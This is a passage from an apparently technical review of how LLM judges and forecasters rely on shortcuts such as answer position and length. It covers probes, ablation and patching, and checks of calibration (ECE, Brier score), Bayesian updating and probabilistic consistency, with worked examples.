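The edits then showed that the judges' verdicts depended on some of the wrong cues. Many judges favour an answer because it comes first or second. Removing the few attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most responsible for this bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%.

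The researchers removed a single direction for length from the judge's activations, and their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with the human labels stayed the same. Removing a shortcut does not make a judge rely on the intended evidence instead.

Patching began to change the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers. Judges in which this happened earlier were no more likely to benefit from a probe (the correlation was 0.06). Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore separate three claims: that a probe can recover the preferred answer from the activations, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the recovered information to reach its verdict. They provide evidence for the first two and state that they have not shown the third.

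A made-up judge with only two numbers in its activation shows how these claims can come apart. Let q be +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if it is worse, and let l be +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The judge picks the first answer whenever

l + 0.01q > 0.

A probe that uses q always identifies the better answer, but the judge always picks the longer one. Patching in the whole activation from a case with the opposite l flips the verdict, because it replaces the length along with the quality. Steering can also mislead. Adding 200 to q makes the judge pick a shorter first answer, but in normal use q never exceeds 1 and never changes a verdict. Setting q to zero and leaving l alone is more informative. It changes no verdicts, which shows that this judge doesn't use quality.

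The corresponding test on a real judge would remove only the direction that the probe uses, on ordinary cases, and compare the effect on the verdicts with that of removing a random direction. If removing the probe's direction changed the verdicts much more, the judge probably depended on something along that direction. If the verdicts stayed the same, the judge might still have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

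Estimating a component's importance without removing it takes less compute but is less reliable. A common method scores each component by its direct contribution to the output. In the 41 judges, these scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of removing the component. Most of that effect passed through later parts of the network, which the method leaves out.

A probe can use information in a judge's activations that the judge does not use. Replacing the judge's verdict with the probe's raised agreement with human labels by an average of about 12 percentage points across eight benchmarks. The gain was about 28 points on the benchmark with misleadingly attractive answers. Leaving aside a safety benchmark, it was only 1 or 2 points on the two benchmarks where length predicted the label least well. There was no gain on two further tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time.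 Because the probe makes the decision in this arrangement, its developers have to test the probe itself for shortcuts.

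## Checking probability outputs

An experimenter can compare a classifier's probabilities with outcomes, with one another and with the strength of the evidence. Most studies compare them with outcomes, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass that test perfectly.

### Where the probability comes from

A probe or an image network computes a score s, and a function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The usual choice for two labels is

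p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

which gives 0.5 for a score of 0 and 0.90 for a score of 2.2.

A language model offers other sources. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used three of them on judges that picked the better of two responses, A or B:

- *Token probability.* Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write. The experimenter takes the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point of the verdict and divides the larger by their sum.
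- *Stated confidence.* The judge writes a number along with its verdict.
- *Agreement.* The experimenter runs the judge ten times with some randomness and records the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

A judge's token probability, stated confidence and agreement across runs can differ for a single verdict. A judge might pick A with a token probability of 0.99, write that it is 80% confident, and pick A in only seven of ten runs. If the judge has already reasoned its way to A, the token probability mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning names A, as with one of Xu's fact-checking judges. Agreement also reflects variation in the reasoning, but it measures only stability, so a judge that always picks the first response would agree with itself every time. Stated confidence is text that the model has learned to write. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026)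 describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Researchers disagree about which source of confidence scores is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can depend on the comparison method, even for the same answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 hard science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability that the model gave to its own answer being true. None of the correlations is high, and with only 50 questions, the differences between them could be noise.

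### Measuring calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability p, a share p has the label. A *reliability diagram* plots, for each group of cases with similar probabilities, the share that has the label against the average probability. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size:

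ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) × |p_k − o_k|,

where group k has n_k of the N cases, an average probability p_k and an observed share o_k. The *Brier score* uses individual cases instead of groups:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²,

where y_i is 1 if case i has the label and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives one of two probabilities to each of 100 scans.

| Probability given | Scans | With pneumonia | Observed share |
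|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

The upper group has a calibration error of 0.1 and the lower group has none. The upper group holds half of the 100 predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The squared errors add up to 8.5 in the upper group and 8.0 in the lower, so the Brier score is (8.5 + 8.0)/100 = 0.165.

If all the cases in a group have the same probability, the Brier score splits into three parts:

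Brier = Σ_k (n_k / N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ_k (n_k / N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o),

where o is the share of all cases that have the label. These parts are miscalibration, *resolution* (how far the groups differ from the overall share) and uncertainty. In the example they are 0.005, 0.09 and 0.25, and 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165.

Resolution matters because a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero. If a model gives every patient the local pneumonia rate of 30%, its ECE and resolution are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.21. The Brier score is also *strictly proper*, as *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) notes. For example, if the chance of pneumonia is 70%, only a forecast of 0.7 gets the best average score.

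Studies of judges usually compare a judge's confidence in its verdict with its accuracy. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning tasks. Some of their results for stated confidence are below.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
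| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Ten of the 14 judges had a Brier score above 0.25, the score a judge would get by stating 50% confidence every time. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy is far below that of guessing between two responses, so the scoring presumably penalised something besides wrong choices, such as verdicts that changed when the responses swapped places. If so, part of the measured overconfidence comes from the stricter scoring. No source of confidence was best for every judge. GPT-4o's ECE was lowest with stated confidence, and Mistral-Nemo's was lowest with token probability.

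Newer models handle stated confidence better in some respects, but not all. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a method using stated confidence improved judges' calibration on three benchmarks. Recent proprietary models kept their accuracy with this method, while older ones lost some. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, newer models were not always better calibrated. Brier scores for stated confidence, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

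### A perfectly calibrated shortcut

Suppose that half of the scans show pneumonia and that the metal token's position matches the label in 90% of them. A classifier that ignores the lungs gives a 0.9 probability of pneumonia when the token is in the position associated with pneumonia and 0.1 when it isn't. At a new hospital, the token's position matches the label only half the time.

| | Original hospitals | New hospital |
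|---|---|---|
| Share with pneumonia at 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| Share with pneumonia at 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.4 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.16 |
| Resolution | 0.16 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.41 |

At the original hospitals, the squared error is 0.01 for nine scans in ten and 0.81 for the tenth, which gives a Brier score of 0.09. Calibration is perfect, and the figures in that column don't show that the classifier ignores the lungs. At the new hospital, the two squared errors are equally common, so the Brier score rises to 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction of 0.5. Resolution falls from 0.16 to zero, and miscalibration rises from zero to 0.16.

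Developers often correct miscalibration by fitting a function that maps a model's probabilities to observed shares. At the new hospital, such a function would turn both 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5. The ECE would be zero again, but the probabilities would be uninformative. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats whether such corrections transfer between domains as a separate question for LLM judges. In the hospital example, a correction fitted at the original hospitals would change nothing, because the probabilities there were already calibrated.

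Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this pattern in five language models they trained on eight text-classification tasks. They conclude that models with lower ECE tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the evidence is mixed. BERT had the highest share of predictions based on shortcuts on both a grammar task (67%) and a question-sorting task (97%), but its ECE was the lowest on the grammar task (0.11) and the highest on the question-sorting task (0.39). Their definition of a shortcut also covers any influential word strongly associated with the label, including "awesome" in a positive review, which most people would call intended evidence.

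### Calibration where the cue and the label disagree

The shortcut classifier's errors cancel out in the overall figures. Among 1,000 scans from the original hospitals, it gives 500 a pneumonia probability of 0.9. Of those 500, 450 show pneumonia and 50 don't. The probability is 0.1 too low for each of the 450 and 0.9 too high for each of the 50, so the errors total 45 in each direction.

Splitting the scans by whether the cue matches the label reveals this. The ECE is 0.1 on the 900 scans where they match and 0.9 on the 100 where they don't. In those 100, none of the scans given a probability of 0.9 show pneumonia, and all of those given 0.1 do.

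Grouping the scans by the token alone would reveal nothing, because 90% of the scans with the token in the pneumonia position show pneumonia. Each group also needs to include both labels, because any probability above zero looks too high in a group of only healthy patients.

If token mismatches are equally common among sick and healthy patients and unrelated to how the lungs look, the 100 mismatched scans are like a random sample of the whole set. A calibrated classifier that uses only the lungs should then stay calibrated on them.

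A classifier that correctly combines both cues would fail this check. If the lungs support odds of 4 to 1 for pneumonia and the token supports 9 to 1, the combined odds are 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. This probability is right on average at the original hospitals but too high for the mismatched scans. The check therefore detects the token's influence, whether or not the designers would accept that influence.

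### Confidence under spurious association

Nobody has a list of the cues a language model might use. Shaowen Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by inventing the facts. They created 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, they picked it at random. They trained small language models on some of these people and tried to detect the models' made-up answers from token probabilities and activations. Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose.

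The researchers also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The models refused less often when ρ was high, and models with a billion parameters were no more resistant to this effect than smaller ones. A surname that strongly predicts a birth city lets a model answer confidently about someone who was not in its training data.

To test existing models, including GPT-5, they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured association by how often the names in the question and in the model's answer occurred together in Wikipedia:

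association = articles containing both / articles containing either.

The models' self-rated confidence and their agreement across ten runs both rose with association. Shaowen Wang and colleagues state that this happened even when the answers were wrong. Some of the rise may be justified, because names that belong together in a true answer also tend to appear in the same articles. The detectors provide better evidence, because their score depends on telling right answers from wrong ones at a similar level of association. On two open-weight models, every detector got worse as association increased, and most were barely better than chance at the highest level.

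Repeated runs do not help here because each run can rely on the same association, so ten matching answers are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

The researchers also analyse a simplified case where a pattern predicts the label 99% of the time in one region of the input space, and the label is random in another. They prove that a broad class of models that generalise well will be confident about every new case in the patterned region. That confidence is calibrated, since 99% of the predictions are right, but it is just as high for the 1% that are wrong.

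### Whether the probability responds to the evidence

When the experimenter withholds the intended evidence and nothing else in the input helps, the model's predicted probability should return to the base rate. If 30% of patients have pneumonia and the experimenter erases the lungs from the image, the model should give 0.30. An answer of 0.50 would overstate the probability of pneumonia, though it may look neutral.

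When the experimenter adds evidence, the probability should move in the right direction and by a reasonable amount. Suppose that a dense shadow appears on 80% of scans with pneumonia and 10% of scans without it. Bayes' theorem gives

P(pneumonia | shadow) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.24/0.31 = 0.77.

For a scan without a shadow, the same calculation gives 0.06/0.69 = 0.09.

The 80% and 10% are estimates, so the test should allow a range. Their ratio, 8, is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the initial odds of pneumonia, 0.30/0.70 or 0.43, by this ratio gives the new odds. If experts consider any ratio between 4 and 16 defensible, the new probability should be between 0.63 and 0.87. A model that moves from 0.30 to 0.99 has moved in the right direction, but this implies that shadows are 231 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. A model that moves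 only to 0.35 implies a ratio of 1.3 and is hardly using the shadow. Showing the model the same shadow a second time should not change its probability again.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave language models evidence of varying relevance and reliability. The models' confidence largely followed the Bayesian rule that supporting evidence should raise confidence in a claim when the evidence was true, but it often departed from Bayesian expectations with other kinds of evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of models that had only been pretrained and found that larger, more capable models followed the theorem more closely.

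Individual errors can still be large. In one example, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) gave a model starting probabilities of 0.50 for a rising market, 0.30 for a falling one and 0.20 for a crisis, followed by some evidence. A reference calculation put most of the probability on the rising market, but the model's token probabilities put almost all of it on the falling one.

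### The average of later probabilities

Before anyone examines a scan in the pneumonia example, the chance of finding a shadow is 0.31. The average of the two possible later probabilities is therefore

0.31 × 0.77 + 0.69 × 0.09 = 0.30,

which equals the starting probability. This is the *martingale property*. If a forecaster expected its probability to rise on average, it should already have raised it.

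He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested six language models on forecasting questions, posts from a debate forum and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and assigned a number to the belief expressed at each point. The researchers then fitted

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

β₁ should be zero. A positive value means that high beliefs tend to rise further than low ones. When the models reasoned step by step, β₁ was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting and 0.103 on the debate forum. At a value of 0.1, a belief of 0.8 changes by 0.06 more in the upward direction at each step than a belief of 0.2. On forecasting questions, a larger departure from zero went with a worse Brier score.

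*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noise in the measured beliefs biases this test. Random noise can't explain the positive values, because if the first measurement is too high by accident, the next will tend to be lower, which makes β₁ smaller. But a systematic change in wording could explain some of them. If models write tentatively at first and firmly at the end, GPT-4o may assign more extreme numbers later even if nothing else has changed.

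The test can also reject a forecaster that updates correctly from a wrong starting point. Suppose the true pneumonia rate is 60% but the forecaster starts at 0.30. Shadows will appear on 52% of scans, and the average probability will rise from 0.30 to 0.44 after the scans, even though every update follows Bayes' theorem.

### Negations and related questions

Probabilities for related claims also have to be consistent with each other, and an experimenter can check this before anyone knows the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used ten such checks. The table gives five, with results for OpenAI's o1-mini and the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across several forecasters. In each pair of figures, the first is for questions from forecasting websites and the second is for questions generated from news articles.

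| Check | Condition | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

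Their measure of inconsistency is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, an opponent can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one on each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The opponent collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. In the table, a violation is any inconsistency at least as serious as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also differ from a total of 1 by 0.1, but their inconsistency is more than five times as large.

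A violation of the rules of probability shows that something other than the evidence has affected the numbers. Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to "A is better" and 0.6 to "B is better", with no ties allowed. The total is 0.3 too high, so at least one of the numbers is off by 0.15 or more, whatever the evidence supports.

The experimenter has to ask about each competing answer separately. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that presenting the answers together makes it impossible to measure whether a model's confidence in them is coherent. This may explain why most models did very well on two consistency measures in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025). Those measures compare the probabilities of possible outcomes of a single event, and a model that assigns all of these probabilities at once can make them consistent.

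More recent forecasters still give inconsistent probabilities when asked about an event and its negation separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and asked it for both probabilities, which should sum to 1. The average squared error of the sums was 0.047, which corresponds to missing 1 by about 0.22.

### Coherent probabilities can still be wrong

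Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that gives 0.5 to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. The classifier that relies on the metal token is also coherent. Depending on the token's position, it gives 0.9 to pneumonia and 0.1 to its absence, or the reverse. The two probabilities sum to 1 in both cases, and the average probability of pneumonia over both positions is the base rate of 0.5.

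The best argument for coherence is that incoherence always has a cost. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. The nearest coherent pair is 45% for both. This pair has a lower total squared error whatever happens:

| Result | Total squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate loses | 0.410 | 0.405 |
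| Candidate wins by 3 points | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Candidate wins by 7 points | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The improvement is tiny in two of the three cases, and it applies only to the total. If the true probabilities were 40% and 30%, the correction would make an exactly correct forecast wrong.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy is also weaker support than it looks, because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that a model's error rate on a general knowledge test also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. Adjusting a forecaster to satisfy particular checks did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. Improving accuracy may sometimes improve consistency, though. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which training a forecaster on outcomes reduced its inconsistencies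 without targeting them.

Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of correcting GPT-5.1's forecasts. In their own method, a smaller model reads a group of related forecasts, along with the reasoning and evidence behind each, and revises the forecasts. They trained this model to produce accurate, consistent forecasts that stay close to the originals.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in nesting violations |
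|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −83% |
| Full method without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, asked to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

A nesting violation occurs when a claim gets a higher probability than a claim it implies. The two corrections that removed every violation either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. Dropping the reward for consistency did not significantly change accuracy, but withholding the reasoning removed most of the gain. The gain therefore came mainly from the evidence and arguments behind the forecasts.
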